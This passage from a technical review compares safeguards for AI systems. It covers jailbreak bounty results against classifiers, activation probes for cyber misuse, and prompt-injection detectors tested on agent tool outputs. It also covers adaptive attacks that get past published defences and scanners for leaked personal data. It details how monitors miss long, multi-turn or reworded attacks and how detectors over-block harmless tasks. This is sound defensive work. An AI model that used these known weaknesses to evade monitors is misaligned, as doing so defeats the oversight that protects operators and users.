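The exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt, roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for those against the older design and 100 hours for the only one against the exchange classifier.

These counts are small, though. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Finding only one is therefore very weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the older one. Testers found a total of eight serious vulnerabilities in the newer designs in 993,000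 queries, and chance alone would produce an improvement this large less than 5% of the time.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have helped the testers, so they probably don't explain the lower rates. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, but Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

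The zero in the cascade's row reflects only what bounty participants could do within the programme's rules. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testing also showed that faults in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

The 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%, but Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, so comparing with the original system overstates how much the new architecture contributed. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks that the system caught, so it isn't strictly a false-positive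 rate, although most flags are probably false if attacks are rare.

### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because security staff ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons, and ordinary programming requests look similar too. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

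A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. An invented example shows why. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 1.75, so the probe raises an alarm at any threshold below that. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

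An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. The weights always add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can together outweigh the important ones, even if each has little weight.

Using the highest token score in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a single harmless token with a high score can then cause a false alarm, and a long prompt has 900,000 tokens that could do so. When Kramár and colleagues applied this rule to a probe trained with attention, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

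As a compromise, the probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average of token scores within each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. In the invented example, with equal weights, a run inside the harmful request averages 10, while a run with one token that scores 10 and nine that score −1 averages only 0.1.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
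|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training directly on long prompts also worked, but the internal values for such prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe overall. The team also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best validation results, but the starting point mattered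 far less than the probe's design.

The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had reworded to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

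Their summary figure, a weighted test error, can hide such failures. It is 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but the 2.6% is not the share of attacks that the probe misses.

Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in sending only prompts with intermediate probe scores to a language model. Prompts with very low scores pass, and those with very high scores raise an alarm. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. The study tested only prompts, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a harmful answer while the model was writing it.

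### A probe with a running memory

The timing of an alarm matters more for agents, because they act during a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe reads the values at one layer of the model, condenses them to 64 numbers per token, and feeds these into a small recurrent network. This network keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at each token, so the probe can use earlier messages in its score without reprocessing them. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

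The labels are also more detailed. A language model divides each recorded conversation into chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation. It then judges each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If uncertain answers could change the verdict, the chunk stays unlabelled. Training used more than a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, which came from automated attacks, deployment data and outside vendors.

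To test the value of these labels, the team trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. Those probes were slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, but much worse at locating it. An operator needs the location to stop a harmful command while letting the rest of the session continue.

The main test compared the probe with three general-purpose language models that read the text, including Kimi K3. The team set each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The gap was much smaller for whole conversations, where the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%.

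Part of the probe's advantage over Kimi K3 on chunks comes from flagging more of them. It flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. The probe still did better when the two were compared at the same false-positive rate, across a range of rates up to 10%, so its looser threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of its false alarms were in harmful conversations, where it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the false alarms in harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful.

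The labels also gave the probe an advantage, because the same process labelled the training and test sets. The probe had therefore learned that judge's standards, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Excluding chunks the judge was uncertain about probably made the test easier for every detector. On a separate set of isolated cybersecurity requests, the three language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

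In 66% of harmful test conversations, the probe's first alarm came in or before the first harmful chunk. In 28% it came later, when an agent might already have carried out a harmful command, and in 6% there was no alarm.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had used successfully against Beam. When attacks flagged by the probe were counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack succeeded for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours without monitoring and for 16 with it. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so the result does not cover attacks adapted to evade it.

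With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on its own graphics processor reduced the service's output by 0.6%. This added a fifth processor to the four that ran Beam, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the existing four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Comparing the false alarms

Reflection AI's 5% and Anthropic's 0.05% measure different things. The 5% is a limit on alarms in a validation set full of deliberately difficult harmless cases, while the 0.05% comes from ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users.

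Even that figure isn't directly comparable, because a session contains many exchanges. A detector that independently flags 0.05% of exchanges would flag about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges each. The subject also affects the comparison. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which resemble requests for help with a cyberattack much more than most conversations resemble requests for help with a biological weapon.

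Many of these tests are easy only for the developer to run, because probes require access to a model's internal values and measuring refusal rates requires access to its traffic. Developers can also compare several designs under similar conditions, so the evidence about design choices is fairly good. Three groups found that probes use far less compute than language models that read the text, and two of those groups measured gains from combining the methods.

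The evidence on robustness is weaker. Each company chose its own attacks, thresholds and grading method, and decided what to publish. Only Anthropic's testers attacked the complete system directly and could adjust their attacks when it refused. Google used prepared attacks and Reflection AI used recorded ones. Tests of this kind made early image detectors look much better than they were. None of the studies measured how many attacks go unnoticed in real traffic.

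### Figures from released models

Error rates also depend on the operator's choices. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and expected some false alarms. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An alarm sends the query to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less than a refusal would, which makes a low threshold easier to justify.

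Anthropic then tightened one safeguard and loosened another. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in July the company added a classifier to block a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary.

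Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic had also widened the safety margin around cyber misuse because the model was more capable, and it acknowledged that this would block some harmless work. Blocking a harmless request inside that margin would usually count as a false positive, but it need not under the card's definition. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. By November it had released the next version, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses. Results for one version of a model and its classifiers may not hold for the next.

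## Experiments with detectors that screen what an agent reads

Indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through text that its user did not write, such as emails, product reviews and calendar entries. The easiest defence to add is a detector that scores each tool output before the agent reads it. Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that this requires no change to the agent or its model. When a score exceeds the threshold, the software either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person what to do.

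Harmless text can also contain instructions. For example, a supplier may email to request a signed contract, and the mail assistant should report the request without acting on it. A detector has to distinguish such requests from instructions aimed at the assistant itself, often without knowing what the user asked for.

### Classifiers that read only the text

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* (2025) is the larger of two small classifiers that label text as benign or malicious. It processes up to 512 tokens at a time, which takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and longer texts must be split. Meta counts text as malicious only if it is an explicit attempt to override instructions from the developer or user, whether or not the attempt would succeed or do any harm. The previous version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally,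 but Meta found that category too broad to be useful.

The classifier caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's private collection of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. The previous version caught only 21.2%, although its AUROC was 0.987, close to the new version's 0.998. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms, so detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the strict thresholds operators need.

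*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a similar classifier, since renamed PIGuard. Li and Liu wanted to stop classifiers from reacting to single words. Attack collections contain the word "ignore" so often that a classifier can learn to flag the word itself, even when a programmer is asking whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one to three such trigger words, then reviewed them by hand. The open classifiers they tested got fewer than 60% of these right, where guessing would get 50%.

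Li and Liu's remedy starts with a classifier trained in the usual way. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged indicated a bias. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and they added these to the training data. The resulting classifier averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary harmless text, attacks and the trigger-word sentences.

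### Detectors built on a language model

Neither classifier knows what the user asked for. A judge, in this context, is a general-purpose language model that reads the user's request together with a tool output. Liu asked two such models whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

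score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A judge's results depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested four prompts with the same model. The least sensitive prompt caught 11% of planted instructions and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while the most sensitive caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. In one dataset, the most sensitive prompt flagged 91% of the harmless emails.

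A known-answer check detects planted instructions by testing whether a separate model follows them. The detector generates a random string and tells this model to repeat it and ignore the tool output that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the tool output instead.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that an ordinary model did this unreliably, raising false alarms on up to 10% of harmless texts in some tasks and missing up to 21% of some attacks. They therefore trained the checking model to be easier to hijack. Training alternated between improving simulated attacks against the current detector and updating the detector to catch them. In their own tests on seven short language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless texts and missed at most 7% of attacks.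 A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its own work. The method works less well when the planted text only distorts the answer to the user's own task, because the checking model then has no competing task to follow.

The detector in Wang, Zou and colleagues' *AgentWatcher* (2026) starts from the agent's next action and works backwards. Suppose the mail assistant is about to send a contract to an unfamiliar address. AgentWatcher first looks for the text that led to this action, using the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token in the context influences each token the model writes. It averages the weights over all the model's layers and over all the tokens in the action, which gives one value A_i for each context token i. It then averages these values over every run of ten neighbouring tokens:

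S_i = (A_i + A_(i+1) + … + A_(i+9)) / 10

The system takes the run with the highest average, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats this for two more places in the context. A second model, the monitor, therefore reads at most 630 tokens, however long the context is. The monitor also receives the user's task, the intended action and a list of rules. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs in order to finish the user's task. The monitor then gives a short reason and a verdict.

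The team tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 71%. The tracing step contributed little to this result, since a monitor that read the whole context stopped just as many attacks. Tracing helped more on some long-document tests. In one, on code completion, 3% of simple attacks succeeded with tracing and 10% without it. Each check took 8.2 seconds on average, so Wang, Zou and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

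### Replaying the tools without the agent

Most of these figures come from the detectors' own developers, and each team used different attacks and different harmless text. Liu's study ran the same tests on fifteen released detectors and two judges to see whether a benchmark score predicts how a detector behaves inside an agent.

Liu first collected tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran these calls directly, with no language model involved and no attack in the simulated environment, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The same procedure produced 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

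To get outputs that contained attacks, Liu placed AgentDojo's own attacks wherever the benchmark lets an outsider write, reran the same calls and compared the outputs with those from the clean run. Liu classified an output as injected if it had changed and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the text of the attack, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output carrying one common type of attack as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

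τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks. Liu added planted instructions to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace would normally write, and took the instructions from a separate benchmark, InjecAgent. The last test used BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. BIPIA's texts are the kind of material an agent might read, but they don't have the format of tool outputs.

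For each detector and test, Liu found the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless items and measured the share of attacks caught at that threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test data favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose one in advance.

### Detection rates on three benchmarks

The table gives results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The columns for harmless outputs use each detector's default threshold, and the columns for attacks caught use the 1% threshold.

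| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
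| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, a classifier released in 2026, caught the most on both agent benchmarks, 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. The judges, which are general-purpose models, caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark. They did worse than the best dedicated detectors and require a much larger model to read every output.

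At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Some harmless outputs received extremely high scores, including a one-line confirmation that a password had been updated. To eliminate those false alarms, Liu had to raise the threshold so far that PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of detectors are in the same order on two tests. It is 1 if all pairs are, 0 if half are and −1 if none are. For detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so the order of two detectors on one benchmark was useless for predicting their order on the other. Tau was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, so roughly 64% of pairs were in the same order. False-positive rates were much more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the agent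 benchmarks, or more than 80% of pairs in the same order.

With only fifteen detectors, a tau of 0.28 could easily be due to chance, but some real agreement is also possible. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, for instance, did well on both agent benchmarks. The study therefore supports treating a detection ranking as unreliable until someone has repeated it on other data, but it doesn't show that rankings never carry over.

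The AgentDojo thresholds also depend on very few outputs. The harmless set has 585 entries, but these are 195 outputs counted once for each of three types of attack, so 1% is about two different outputs. This makes some results imprecise, such as the Llama judge's 55.3%, which has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's interval is only 0% to 4.4%, so imprecision can't explain its poor result.

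DataSentinel, which was not among Liu's fifteen detectors, also did worse outside its developers' own tests. Wang, Zou and colleagues, whose team includes one of its developers, found that it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo only from 22% to about 14%. False alarms were a bigger problem. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 99% to 42%. On a test of finding passages in long documents, performance fell from 100% to 8%.

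### How false alarms block whole tasks

A single task usually involves several tool outputs, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs came from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of these outputs, so each output had a 69.9% chance of passing. If false alarms were independent, the share of tasks with at least one would be

1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 0.71

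Liu measured 69.1%, so an employee using an agent with this detector would lose about two tasks in three even without any attacks.

The same calculation for PIGuard also gives about 71%, but Liu measured 59.8%. The formula tends to overestimate because several false alarms often occur in the same task, and a task can be blocked only once. Tasks also differ in length, and short ones give the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

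Even a low false-positive rate can block a large share of long tasks. At a rate of 1% per output, independent false alarms would block about 3.5% of tasks as short as AgentDojo's and about 39% of tasks with fifty outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs and about 11 of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs. Those flags would have stopped 1.6% of the τ-bench tasks.

These figures are based on the assumption that any alarm ends the task. Software that drops the flagged output and carries on may lose less. Wang, Zou and colleagues also ran PIGuard on AgentDojo, and with no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%, far less than Liu's figure would suggest. Differences in how the software handled flagged outputs may explain the gap. But on WASP, the same detector reduced the share of tasks completed from 99% to 8%, so an operator can't assume the loss will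 be small.

Tests on ordinary text reveal little of this problem. In Liu's study, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. In Fomin's, it flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, which were mostly ordinary prompts and emails. Tool outputs have field names, brackets and short values in place of sentences. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. At the 1% threshold, however, it still caught only 3% of attacks.

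Configuration can matter as much as the choice of detector. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. It flagged 4.4% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled as tool results and 85.6% when they had a generic label. Liu also tried giving Sheltron the user's request, a use its documentation doesn't cover, and the rate rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. An operator can find such problems before launch with little effort by replaying harmless tool calls. The results are likely to be informative because false-positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks.

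### What the training data explains

PIGuard's reputation for catching indirect injection was based partly on results from BIPIA. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai, used BIPIA's emails and tables to test detectors on material they were not designed for. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and the comparison concluded that it was a strong guardrail. But all the harmless examples were ordinary prompts from another dataset, so a detector could have scored perfectly on the email test by flagging every email and no prompts, without recognising any attacks.

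The material was also less new to PIGuard than assumed in the comparison. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test attacks appeared in PIGuard's training data, so its developers had followed normal practice. But both halves were produced by the same process and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables. When Liu used just the test half, PIGuard's detection rate fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%.

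PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording showed no advantage when the surrounding text changed, but with only nine new attacks, the test could have missed a small advantage.

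Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on datasets that contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent in the five relevant datasets its developers used. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form.

That explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but these were the only two detectors with enough published data to check, and Liu's search could find only exact copies. Sheltron is a partial exception, because its developers also trained it on agent-style inputs but it caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks, not only their format. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much like the direct prompt injections on which Prismor's developers trained it, which may be why Prismor did so much better there than on τ-bench.

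Fomin found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions by training new classifiers (activation probes) on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. In the usual test, which holds back some examples from each dataset, a probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

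One reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. A classifier trained only to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. But mixed datasets also had large gaps. On one with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

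Despite an AUROC of 0.912, the Llama probe caught only 53.1% of indirect injections from datasets it had not trained on, at a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless texts. Results for a single dataset were even less predictable. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

Fomin and Liu used different detectors and methods, which makes their shared finding more credible. A detector will probably do worse on an operator's own data than on a published benchmark, but neither study offers a way to calculate how much worse.

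### Attacks that the benchmarks leave out

All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA covers other goals, and Liu found large gaps in what the detectors caught. The hardest attacks were instructions to carry out an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and the next best detector caught 39%. The Qwen judge caught most of the attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question. An instruction to slant the summary of a supplier's offer would belong to that last group. Liu asked the judges mainly about actions, so different wording might close part of the gap, but it would probably cause more false alarms.

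Benchmarks also underrepresent legitimate instructions. In their review of prompt-injection research, Wang, Li and colleagues note that the user's request fully specifies most benchmark tasks, whereas real users often ask an agent to follow a configuration file or do what an email says. A defence that discards every instruction in a tool output does well on such benchmarks but fails when users make these requests. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, AgentWatcher stopped every attack but also blocked some legitimate work, because harmless instructions were sometimes hard to tell from malicious ones.

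The attacks in Liu's tests were also fixed in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers got past twelve published defences. The attackers' success rate was above 90% against most of them, although most of the twelve were originally reported to have rates near zero. An adaptive attacker can use any attack in a fixed collection and can also look for better ones, so the detection rate against such an attacker can't be higher than the rate against the best attack in the collection. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Horizon-Labs's 82.2% on AgentDojo is optimistic for a company that expects determined attackers, though an attacker who only reuses old text may succeed no more often than the benchmark's attacks.

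The false-positive rates don't have this limitation, because a detector that blocks two in three harmless tasks will block them no matter what attackers do. Sheltron's developers describe their detector as one signal for a larger system, and tell operators to enforce permissions separately at the point where the agent acts.

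## Experiments on finding sensitive data in outputs

Detectors that screen inputs miss many attacks, and some leaks happen without an attack, so operators also check what a system sends out. The difficulty depends on the data. A short program can recognise a card number by its fixed form, but names have no such form, a confidential report can leak in other words, and a colleague's diagnosis may be appropriate in one email but not in another. Two other kinds of leak don't show in the wording of an answer. An eavesdropper can infer the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic, and an intruder can hide a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in text that looks ordinary.

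### Patterns and checksums

The simplest scanners search for a format, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, or the fixed prefix and length of a cloud company's access keys. Other numbers can have the same format, so many scanners also verify a checksum. The Luhn formula determines the last digit of a card number from the others. To check a number, the scanner doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. For a valid number, the total is divisible by ten. In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, which gives 30. The checksum removes about 90% of chance matches. An order number can still pass, so many rules also look for a word such as "card" nearby.

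Studies of these scanners often report F1, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a system that uses rules to detect structured identifiers. The rules had an F1 of 95.5% for bank cards, 88% for Russian taxpayer numbers, and 100% for both email addresses and tokens, the category closest to access keys.

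Results for the same scanner can differ widely between tests. Presidio is an open-source tool, originally from Microsoft, that relies heavily on pattern rules. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), it found every US social security number and every internet address, even in unfamiliar kinds of text. In *PIIBench* (2026), it found none of the 23 card numbers, and its overall F1 was 14%. One possible cause is strict scoring, since PIIBench counts a hit only if the scanner marks exactly the right characters and names the right type. Another is invented card numbers, since a scanner that verifies checksums rejects numbers that fail the check.

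False alarms are common when ordinary text contains many numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio caught about 75% of the personal data in maths tutoring transcripts, but only one in four of its alarms was correct. Patterns can also miss identifiers written in unusual forms. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio caught 2% of partial identifiers and 7% of disguised ones.

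A company that scans for its own keys has an easier task because it knows their exact format and can list the ones in use. The filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks used such a list.

### Recognisers trained on examples

A trained recogniser uses the surrounding words, so it can distinguish a passport number from a part number and can find names. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents a small recogniser from Cisco that covers twelve kinds of identifier, though not names. One part of the model detects which kinds are present anywhere in the text. Another part scores every token, and the system keeps a token marked as one kind of identifier only if the first part also found that kind. Because this check removes many lookalikes, the second part can use a lower threshold and find more identifiers.

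Hsu and Berlin compared their detector with three released ones. For each detector and each kind of identifier, they chose a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The limit applies to each kind separately, so a scanner for all twelve kinds could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations. They then measured recall on two collections of synthetic text, AI4Privacy and Nemotron. The table gives some of the results. The first figure in each cell is recall against Cisco's labels for what counts as an identifier, and the second is recall against the collection's own labels.

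| Identifier and collection | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, AI4Privacy | 99.9% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 98.2% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 99.0% |
| Phone number, AI4Privacy | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
| Card number, AI4Privacy | 97.6% / 95.5% | 68.5% / 57.3% | 56.8% / 41.6% | – |
| Social security number, AI4Privacy | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | – | – |
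| Internet address, Nemotron | 98.6% / 99.9% | 72.1% / 99.5% | 65.2% / 92.2% | – |

Cisco's detector has a recall of 92.3% for social security numbers when scored against Cisco's labels, but only 23.7% when the same output is scored against AI4Privacy's. AI4Privacy often labels a number as a social security or passport number when nothing in the sentence indicates that it is one. Hsu and Berlin dropped such cases, which made up 59% to 86% of the combined positives in five categories. Words naming the category appeared in 54% of the examples that both sets of labels accepted, but in only 0.24% of those that Cisco dropped. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the dropped cases and agreed with Cisco on about 70% of them, so many remain arguable.

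The Cisco detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its developers' labels and in 9 of 14 under the original labels. The second count is fairer because Cisco used the same language model, GPT-5 Mini, to label the training data, the test data and the conversations used to set the thresholds, so the detector had already learned the labeling standard used in the first count.

When the other detectors missed an identifier that both sets of labels accepted, they had usually detected the number but given it the wrong type. One labelled a German card number as a phone number, so an operator who blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers would let it through. Cisco's recall also varied by language. On examples of three kinds of identifier that both sets of labels accepted, it was about 97% or higher in six European languages and about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

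Other studies report lower recall. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its own model had a recall of 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 64% to 67%, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was correct. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports a recall of 60.5% for a hybrid system, 43.7% for GPT-4o and 36.2% for trained recognisers, although those recognisers covered only a few general types of PII.

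A large language model is not a safe replacement for the older tools. In *Mind the Gap*, one such model had the best overall F1 but missed 22.3% of the names in unfamiliar text, while spaCy, a conventional recogniser, missed 4.9%. Presidio missed no social security numbers in the same test, so an operator would probably do better with rules for numbers and a recogniser for names than with any single tool.

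### Matching answers against protected text

An operator who knows which documents must stay inside the organization can compare answers with them. FINOS suggests using fingerprints made by hashing, which turns a text into a short code that is always the same for the same text. To catch excerpts, software can hash every overlapping run of, say, ten words in the protected documents and store the codes in an index, then hash each ten-word run in an answer and look up its code. The lookups take little computing, and the index need not contain readable text. FINOS gives no figures for how well fingerprints work.

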